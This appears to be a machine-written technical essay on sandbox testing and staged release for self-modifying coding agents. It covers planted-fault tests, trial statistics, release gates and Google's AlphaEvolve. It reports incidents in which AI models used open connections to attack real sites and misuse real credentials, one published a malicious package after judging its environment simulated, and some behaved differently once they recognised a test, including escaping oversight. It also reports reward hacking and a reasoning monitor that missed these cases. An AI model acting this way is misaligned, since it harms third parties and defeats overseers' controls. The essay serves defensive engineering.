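An experiment can run for months in a faulty sandbox without any visible problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. But Anthropic's first count is consistent with it, at six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's later assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, so at least six months passed between the first known misuse of an open connection and its discovery.

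The connection was probably open in every run of the affected environments, regardless of what the model did with it. If so, one request from inside the environment to a server the testers owned would have quickly revealed the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path beforehand would have helped, and that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

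### Seven planted faults

A planted fault is a small, harmless fault that a team introduces on purpose to see whether a control catches it. For the bug-fixing agent, most planted faults can be ordinary scripts. The launcher starts each script in a fresh sandbox, under the same user account and settings as a new version of the agent. The script's actions don't depend on a language model's output, so the team knows exactly what should happen.

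| Planted fault | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Endless loop: a background program that only counts | The host ends the environment after 60 minutes, and the launcher records the time limit as the reason | The program is still running after 61 minutes, or the log gives no reason |
| Overspending run: a script that keeps repeating a short model call | The broker refuses the call that would take the total past $4 | A later call succeeds, or the broker's total differs from the provider's bill |
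| Write to a grader file: a script that tries to add a blank line to the test runner | The write fails, and the file's checksum stays the same | The checksum changes |
| Request to a blocked address: a script that contacts a server the team owns | Nothing reaches the server, the firewall logs the attempt, and a person sees the entry that day | The server receives a request, or the firewall has no record of one |
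| Read of a decoy credential: a script that opens a file with a fake key, then offers the key to the broker | An alert names the sandbox and the file, and the broker rejects the key | No alert arrives, or the broker makes the call |
| Corrupted archive entry: one changed character in a stored version, in a copy of the archive | The launcher finds the wrong checksum and sets the entry aside | The launcher uses the entry as a parent |
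| Failed stop signal: an engineer disconnects the watchdog during a harmless run | Within five minutes, the broker refuses model calls and the host freezes the sandbox | A program or a model call continues after that |

The expected results have to come from the access inventory, not the sandbox's settings. EDRM (2026) compares the summer's incidents and finds that the controls failed in different ways. In a case at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, the list of permitted addresses was too broad. A test that uses the firewall's rules to decide which addresses should be blocked would miss that mistake, because the firewall would be following those rules correctly.

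The blocked-address test needs a server that the team owns, so that nobody else receives the request if the block fails. The server's log also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the firewall. Somebody should first contact the server from outside the sandbox, because every sandbox would pass if the server were switched off. The script should try IPv4, IPv6 and a name lookup separately.

Invented names need the same care. In one of Irregular's tests, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, which models then attacked. The bug-fixing agent's synthetic records will contain invented customers, whose web addresses should all use domains that the team has registered or that internet standards bodies reserve for examples.

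A decoy credential grants no access. Since the script can read the file containing the decoy inside the sandbox, this fault tests whether the alarm works, not whether the sandbox boundary holds. A second decoy on the host, where nothing in the sandbox should be able to read it, would reveal an escape. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, three US agencies recommend such decoys, which they call canaries, for detecting agents that have exceeded their permitted access. Both decoys can stay in place during real runs, though the one inside the sandbox will cause some false alarms because an agent that searches every file for a word will also open the decoy.

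For the write test, the team should also submit an edit containing a changed copy of the scoring program, which the gate's file check should reject. For the stop test, the team should disable the broker's cut-off in one trial and the host's freeze in another, to see whether each works without the other. OpenAI expected an automatic stop in September and discovered during a real incident that it did not work.

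A test that has never failed may be unable to detect a broken control. To check, the team can remove one control at a time in a spare sandbox and run the matching fault, which should then produce the sign of failure the test looks for. For example, if the team opens the firewall only to its own server, the fault's request should reach that server.

A server log that shows whether a request arrived is a better way to decide whether a trial passed than another model's opinion, because the tested model's reasoning doesn't affect what the log records. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. The monitors that block actions during a run caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because that reasoning led it to classify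 the environment as simulated.

#### The layers that the plan covers

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar column, describes a public scheme that divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and records. The column's author has a commercial interest in the subject as chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, but the list is a useful check for gaps.

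The planted faults test resource limits, files, network, credentials and records directly. They only partly test control over actions, through the gate and the stop signal. They do not test isolation from the host, because no harmless script can stand in for an unknown flaw in a kernel or a virtual machine.

For that layer, Anthropic now asks outside testers to let the model look for a way out before an evaluation starts. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The US agencies sensibly add that AI systems should be used for such attacks only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems.

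The seven-layer scheme also rates how strongly each layer enforces its limits. At the second-lowest level, a program inside the sandbox can ignore the limit. For example, it can ignore a proxy setting and connect directly. A planted script that obeys the setting would not reveal this problem, so the script should ignore any settings that depend on its cooperation.

### When to repeat the plan

The team should run the full plan before the first cycle, after any emergency stop, and after any change to the host, firewall, sandbox image, broker, launcher, gate or watchdog. The US agencies advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, lists of permitted addresses and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents. Their guidance is voluntary, but CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the federal government's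 most detailed advice on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

Some checks belong at the start of every run. Anthropic wants testers to verify the network configuration before each evaluation. Irregular wants to revalidate its environments each time because the outside world also changes, for example when someone registers a domain that matches a fictional company. Before the agent starts, the launcher can send a request that should be blocked and read the decoy in each fresh sandbox. If this takes five seconds per sandbox, it would add about 19 minutes to a run of 224 edits and evaluations. Each check should leave a log entry, and a missing entry is a reason not to start the agent. If an identical entry appears after the agent has started, it is a real alert.

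The results should go into a record of each run's exact configuration. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to ask, months later, whether its tests ran through a faulty set-up. Anthropic's own search shows how hard this is to reconstruct. Its first scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding the January incident. With a record for each run, a team could find the affected runs by configuration and read only those.

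### What 60 clean trials show

A single pass shows that a control can work, but a control may also fail occasionally, for instance when two sandboxes start at the same moment. Repeated trials put a limit on how often this happens. If a control fails in a share $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent, the probability that 60 in a row will pass is

$$(1-p)^{60}$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p = 1-0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$. If the control failed more than about 5% of the time, 60 clean trials would happen less than once in twenty attempts, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%.

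This limit applies to one fault at a time, so the whole plan takes 420 trials, 60 for each of the seven faults. Dividing 60 trials among all seven would give each fault eight or nine, and eight clean trials only show that the failure rate is below about 31%. Most trials are quick, but each endless-loop trial takes an hour, so running 60 of them in six sandboxes at once takes ten hours. For the overspending test, the broker can call a dummy provider that returns fixed answers and usage figures, with a few trials on the real provider so that the team can compare the bill.

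Running 60 trials is easier than making them independent. If the trials run on six hosts and the likely fault is a mistake in setting up a host, the ten trials on each host will all pass or all fail. The team then effectively has six trials, and even if all of them pass, it can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 39%. Spreading the trials over more hosts helps more than repeating them on the same ones. If any trial fails, the team restarts the count for that fault after the repair, because the earlier passes tested a different configuration.

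Even 60 properly independent trials are unlikely to reveal a rare fault. A gap that opens in 1 of 10,000 runs has a 99.4% chance of appearing in none of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean trials.

The limit also covers only the faults that the team planted. A script tries one forbidden action, whereas an agent looking for a gap can try hundreds and concentrate on the most promising. How often agents look for gaps depends heavily on the task. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but these rates are thousands of times higher than the rate Irregular gives for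 its tests.

Anthropic advises testers to confirm that each task can be solved, since a stuck agent often looks for a workaround. The bug-fixing team did this by dropping the bugs that its substitutes could not reproduce.

A sandbox can also pass every test and still be badly designed. In the tests that the UK AI Security Institute had to stop in July, agents had deliberately been given internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. A blocked-address test would have found nothing wrong, because the connection was intentional. The institute paused its highest-risk tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

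### One faulty meta-edit in two set-ups

An invented example can show how much difference a production credential makes to the damage. All the figures in it are illustrative.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's meta agent uses a template whenever it writes a new tool. Under the old template, a tool stops after three attempts if a service does not confirm an action. A meta-edit removes that limit, so the tool queries the model for the next step and retries until it receives a confirmation. The simulated services nearly always confirm, so the edit passes the gate, and 20 later runs inherit the template. Then a service accepts an action but loses the confirmation.

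In the sandbox, each of the 20 runs keeps making model calls until it reaches its $4 cap. Suppose the broker uses a simple rule that counts only finished calls, so that a call in progress can add up to $0.50. The most that the runs can lose in model fees is

$$20\times(\$4.00+\$0.50)=\$90$$

A broker that sets money aside before each call would reduce this to $80.

In the other set-up, the agent holds a token that can write to the live bookings database. One tool there has a similar fault, but it retries without calling the model. The database stores each booking, but the confirmation gets lost, so the tool writes the booking again, ten times a second. If staff take two hours to stop it by hand, slightly less than OpenAI needed in September, the loop makes 72,000 writes.

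| Set-up | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without production credentials | 20 runs × $4.50 | At most $90 in model fees |
| Production write token, with a manual stop after two hours | 10 writes × 7,200 seconds | 72,000 writes |
| Production write token that expires after 15 minutes | 10 writes × 900 seconds | At most 9,000 writes at this speed |

The short-lived token prevents seven-eighths of the writes, but only if neither the agent nor its scaffold can renew it. Even 9,000 false bookings would be hard to separate from the real ones customers made in the same 15 minutes. These figures are for a single loop. If all 20 runs had a token and the database could keep up, they would make 1.44 million writes in two hours.

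The $90 excludes machine costs, staff time spent on the investigation, and the work in any versions that staff have to quarantine. It also depends on the sandbox being closed. In Irregular's tests, models found real companies' credentials through the open connection and used them, although the exercise was supposed to involve only fictional companies.

The number of writes is a poor measure of harm. Writing the same value to the same record 72,000 times may change nothing after the first write, while PocketOS lost its production database to a single deletion, which a 15-minute token would not have prevented. The count also omits any private data the agent reads and any effects the writes have in other systems, such as sending a confirmation email or charging a customer's card.

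## Moving a result from the sandbox into production

The retry template in the last example passed the gate because the simulated services nearly always confirmed an action. An edit can also cause harm in production because it suits the sandbox too well. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes in its memory file that recreating the database is the quickest way to remove bad rows. This is good advice in the sandbox, where the rows are synthetic and the launcher supplies a new database for every bug. The note raises the score and passes every test, but it becomes dangerous once the agent can log in to a live database.

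Gains may also fail to carry over. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved a scaffold that raised a model's score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 77.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger codebases, the same scaffold scored 13.3%, while the original scaffold scored 16.7%. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign of the 27-point gain. The Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold did carry over, scoring 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro.

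A good sandbox result is therefore only a reason to consider a release. The decision belongs to people, or to a system that the agent cannot change. In Loom, a small self-modifying coding agent, one agent edits a copy of the code in a virtual machine, and a second agent outside the virtual machine merges the edit if 90 tests pass, according to the developer's post *First Light*. The developer admits that the second agent "promotes blindly" and that a subtle regression could get through.

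Loom's first agent can also edit the test files, and it was instructed to do so for its first edit. The tests run on the host, so the edited code leaves the virtual machine before anyone has decided to trust it. This mattered little while the edits were as small as adding line numbers to a file viewer.

### From a patch to a clean build

For the bug-fixing agent, the launcher exports a patch, a plain-text list of the differences between the version in production and the winning version. It does not export the winning version's disk or a paused virtual machine, because either could contain a background program, an altered library or a stored answer that no reviewer would see. If the patch is long, the team can undo one change at a time in the sandbox and leave out the changes that don't clearly affect the score.

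Reviewers tend to skim prompts and memory files because they look like notes, but the model acts on them just as it acts on the output of code. A display that reveals invisible characters helps, since the model's input can include instructions that reviewers wouldn't otherwise see.

| Part of the patch | What to look for | A line that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Missing limits and checks, new outside connections | A retry loop with no maximum |
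| Prompts | Statements that are true only in the sandbox | "Email from this machine never reaches anyone" |
| Memory files | Habits that are harmless only in the sandbox | "Recreate the database if a test leaves bad rows" |
| Generated tools | Actions that the tool's description leaves out | A file formatter that also runs shell commands |

A build machine that no agent has used then applies the patch to the company's own copy of the scaffold. It downloads the listed packages again and checks each against its checksum. The team runs the rebuilt agent on bugs the winning version has already attempted. If the rebuilt agent does clearly worse, the winning version depended on something outside the patch, and the team has to find out what.

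The last offline test uses the current model, packages and permission rules, because stored scores can go out of date, as the retesting experiments showed. It can use the 82 reserved bugs, bugs that programmers have closed since the team exported its data, or both. After this test, the deployment system accepts only files that match the checksum of the tested build.

### From a shadow run to live work

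In a shadow run, the new version of the agent runs alongside the live system but cannot act on it. The deployment system sends it a scrubbed copy of each new bug report and stores its fix where programmers can compare it with their own. This tests the agent on current work, but not how the live system would react to the agent's actions. For example, it would not reveal a retry fault that appears only when a real service loses a confirmation.

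The next stage therefore gives the agent a small share of the real work. Suppose the company receives 200 bug reports a week and a fault affects one report in 50. By the same calculation as for the planted faults, the agent must handle 149 reports for the team to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The time this takes depends on the agent's share of the reports.

| Stage | Reports per week | What the agent's work can change | Time to reach 149 reports |
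|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 200 | Nothing | Under a week |
| 5% of the work | 10 | A branch that a programmer has to approve | 15 weeks |
| 25% of the work | 50 | A branch that a programmer has to approve | 3 weeks |
| All of the work | 200 | A branch that a programmer has to approve | Under a week |

A first week at 5% with no failures is almost no evidence that this fault is absent, since ten reports have only an 18% chance of revealing it. The shadow run should catch most faults that are visible in the fixes themselves, so the 5% share is needed mainly to reveal faults that appear only when the agent acts. If 15 weeks is too long, the team can increase the share sooner, but it should keep in mind how few reports it has seen.

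Google releases some machine-written code in a similar way. *ECO* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to make Google's existing code more efficient. The code's owners must approve each change, services usually roll out gradually, and monitoring tools automatically undo changes that cause regressions. Fewer than 0.5% of ECO's changes are undone. That is encouraging, but an edit that only has to make existing code faster is easier to check than a new scaffold.

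Before the first live report, the team should test the rollback by switching to the new version and back with work in progress, to confirm that the old version can still read whatever the new one has written. Backups should be out of the agent's reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which one failure could reach both the primary data and the recovery data.

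#### Who holds the credentials

The deployment system keeps the production credentials at every stage, including full release. Like the broker in the sandbox, it uses its own token to carry out only permitted requests, such as opening a branch.

This arrangement can also make retries harmless. Jarmak recommends recording an identifier for each outside action before attempting it, so that any retry carries the same identifier and the receiving system can return the earlier result. Under this rule, the retry loop that wrote 72,000 bookings would have created only one booking. The deployment system has to assign the identifier when it assigns the job, because a faulty tool could generate a new one for every attempt.

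Jarmak also distinguishes a gate, which prevents a rejected action, from an advisory review, which can record the rejection but not stop the action. A team can find out which it has by submitting a harmless patch, rejecting it, and trying to deploy it anyway.

### Releasing an agent that goes on editing itself

So far, the production agent is a task agent without its meta agent. Its files are read-only, and it has no command to start a self-edit. The meta agent stays in the sandbox, where scrubbed records of live work can guide the next experiment. Each new version goes through the release procedure again.

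In a system like *Hyperagents*, the team can delete the meta agent's files and test whether the rest still works. The DGM has no separate meta agent, so the team has to remove the self-editing instruction and block the agent from writing to its own code, while the shared editing tools remain.

Releasing the meta agent as well is a much larger step, because the agent soon replaces the version that reviewers approved. If it accepts one edit a day, after 30 days it has run 31 versions and the reviewers have read one. In effect, they would be approving the procedure that accepts edits, and there is little evidence for such procedures. The gate in The Infinity Machine has made only one decision, a rejection. A weekly release from the sandbox delays each improvement by a few days but lets somebody read every version.

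A team can easily cross the line between the two kinds of release by accident. A memory file that the agent writes during live work and reads on later jobs changes its behaviour, just as a new prompt does. The production version should therefore start each job with the same approved memory and send any new notes to the sandbox, where the team can test them like other edits.

Liu and colleagues call for a fresh review of the execution boundary before anyone uses a system like theirs outside its sandbox, and for an explicit safety review of any wider set of permitted actions. They also discourage unconstrained use of the scaffolds their system evolved, even though those scaffolds did well on new benchmarks.

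Ganesan applies a stricter rule in the Infinity Machine, where a person takes every action outside the sandbox. Even when the system chooses its own research problem, it ends the run with a report and cannot submit anything. Before publishing a result, Ganesan checked it again on his own machine and disclosed the use of AI. For one quantum result, the final certificate took about 45 minutes of processor time for each endpoint. The rule works well for a handful of results but would be hard to maintain for an agent that handles hundreds of small jobs a day. In that case, people can decide which versions and kinds of action to permit, and keep individual approval for actions that nobody can undo.

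### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolved code that went from a simulator into production. Its language models repeatedly rewrite programs, and automatic graders score the results. In this case it rewrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, not its own scaffold. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, compares AlphaEvolve with four other systems that score candidates offline, and AlphaEvolve is the only one of the five with a reported production deployment.

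The problem was stranded capacity. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. Borg, Google's scheduling system, first finds the machines that can run a job and then ranks them, partly by a scoring rule. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, prints the rule that AlphaEvolve found. If a job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, then

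$$\text{score} = -\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the machine with the highest score is preferred. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free gives $c=m=0.5$ and a score of −3. A machine with 40 cores and 20 GB free gives $c=0.1$ and $m=0.8$, and a score of about −9. The job would leave the second machine with 36 free cores and only 4 GB, so those cores would probably be stranded. The two fractions penalise this imbalance.

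AlphaEvolve developed the rule against a simulator that used historical snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity. Google then tested it on recent workloads not used in the search, found that it beat the existing rule, and rolled it out to the whole fleet. According to the white paper, measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

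The claim is plausible, but the white paper's account of the rollout gives no simulated figure to compare with the 0.7%, no margin of error and no explanation of how Google separated the rule's effect from changes in workload. It also doesn't mention an earlier trial on a few clusters, though Google may well have run one.

When Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the result in May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year. Google Cloud has repeated the 0.7% figure. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and reported new gains, such as 20% less excess writing in the Spanner database, but did not revisit the scheduling rule. All of these figures come from Google.

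This release was easier than releasing an agent. Borg had already excluded unsuitable machines, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. The rule is also a few lines long and depends on only two numbers, so the white paper can show its output for every combination in a single picture. No such picture could show everything a scaffold with prompts, memory and tools might do. Google gives the rule's readability as one reason for preferring it to a neural network trained by trial and error.

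Google checked riskier code more thoroughly. When AlphaEvolve rewrote compiler-generated code for running a language model, the grader compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### Does withholding access make experiments unrealistic?

A critic can argue that an agent improved without live access has only learned to work in a simulation. Simulated services omit failures that their developers never thought of, and a search over 80 versions makes the problem worse because it keeps the versions that score best in the simulation. The infrastructure survey warns that evolved policies can overfit their evaluator. The model may also recognise that it is in a test and be more careful than it would be in production, or less careful, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it mistook a real network for a simulation.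 Either way, the team would release the agent without having seen how it behaves in production.

Recorded traffic can partly show whether a sandbox result will hold in production. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested new models in the GPT-5 series on prompts from real use. The results predicted misbehaviour after release substantially better than existing evaluations did. With real prompts, the models treated the situation as a test far less often than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in production. An audit of the simulated answers would also have exposed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before its release.

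The bug-fixing experiment already has this advantage because its reports come from real customers. But although simulated tools showed promise in the same study, tools that depend on outside state were hard to simulate realistically. A recording contains responses only to the requests made at the time, so if version 40 sends a service a new request, the launcher should log the gap instead of fabricating a response.

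A better simulator can produce results for new questions, but slowly. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a "digital twin" of Borg that restores the saved state of real clusters and runs the scheduler on them. Each result takes 1 to 18 hours, however much computing power is available, so testing 80 versions one after another could take 60 days.

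Akhauri and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict the results. Its rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.9 on average, and at up to 0.99. But the model learns from the twin's logged results, so it inherits any mistakes in the twin, and a search that relied on the model alone could also exploit the model's own errors. A sensible compromise is to use the fast predictor during the search and the slow simulator for the few best versions.

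Some failures will still not appear in the sandbox. For those, the team can add narrow read-only access, one permission at a time so that it can tell which ones help. In the bug-fixing experiment, 30 of the 54 bugs that the substitutes could not reproduce involved payments. The broker could offer one fixed query that returns the payment provider's response to a past test charge. The team would run the same version with and without the query, count how many of the 30 bugs can be reproduced only with it, and remove the permission if the number is close to zero.

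Jarmak gives a similar rule for live authority. This authority should widen one step at a time within one kind of action, and good results with one kind should not count as evidence about another. An agent that has safely read payment records for a month has not shown that it can safely issue refunds.

The critic is right that a sandbox cannot reproduce every way a live system reacts to a write. But giving the experiment write access would expose that system to all 80 versions, including the broken ones, most of which nobody would have read. A staged release exposes it to one reviewed version, on 5% of the work.

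The risk that a model recognizes tests is harder to address, because a model that behaves well through the shadow run and the first 149 reports may still behave differently in a situation that none of them contained. To cover that case, the deployment system needs limits that apply whether or not the model believes the work is real, such as accepting at most 20 new branches a day and having no command for deleting data.
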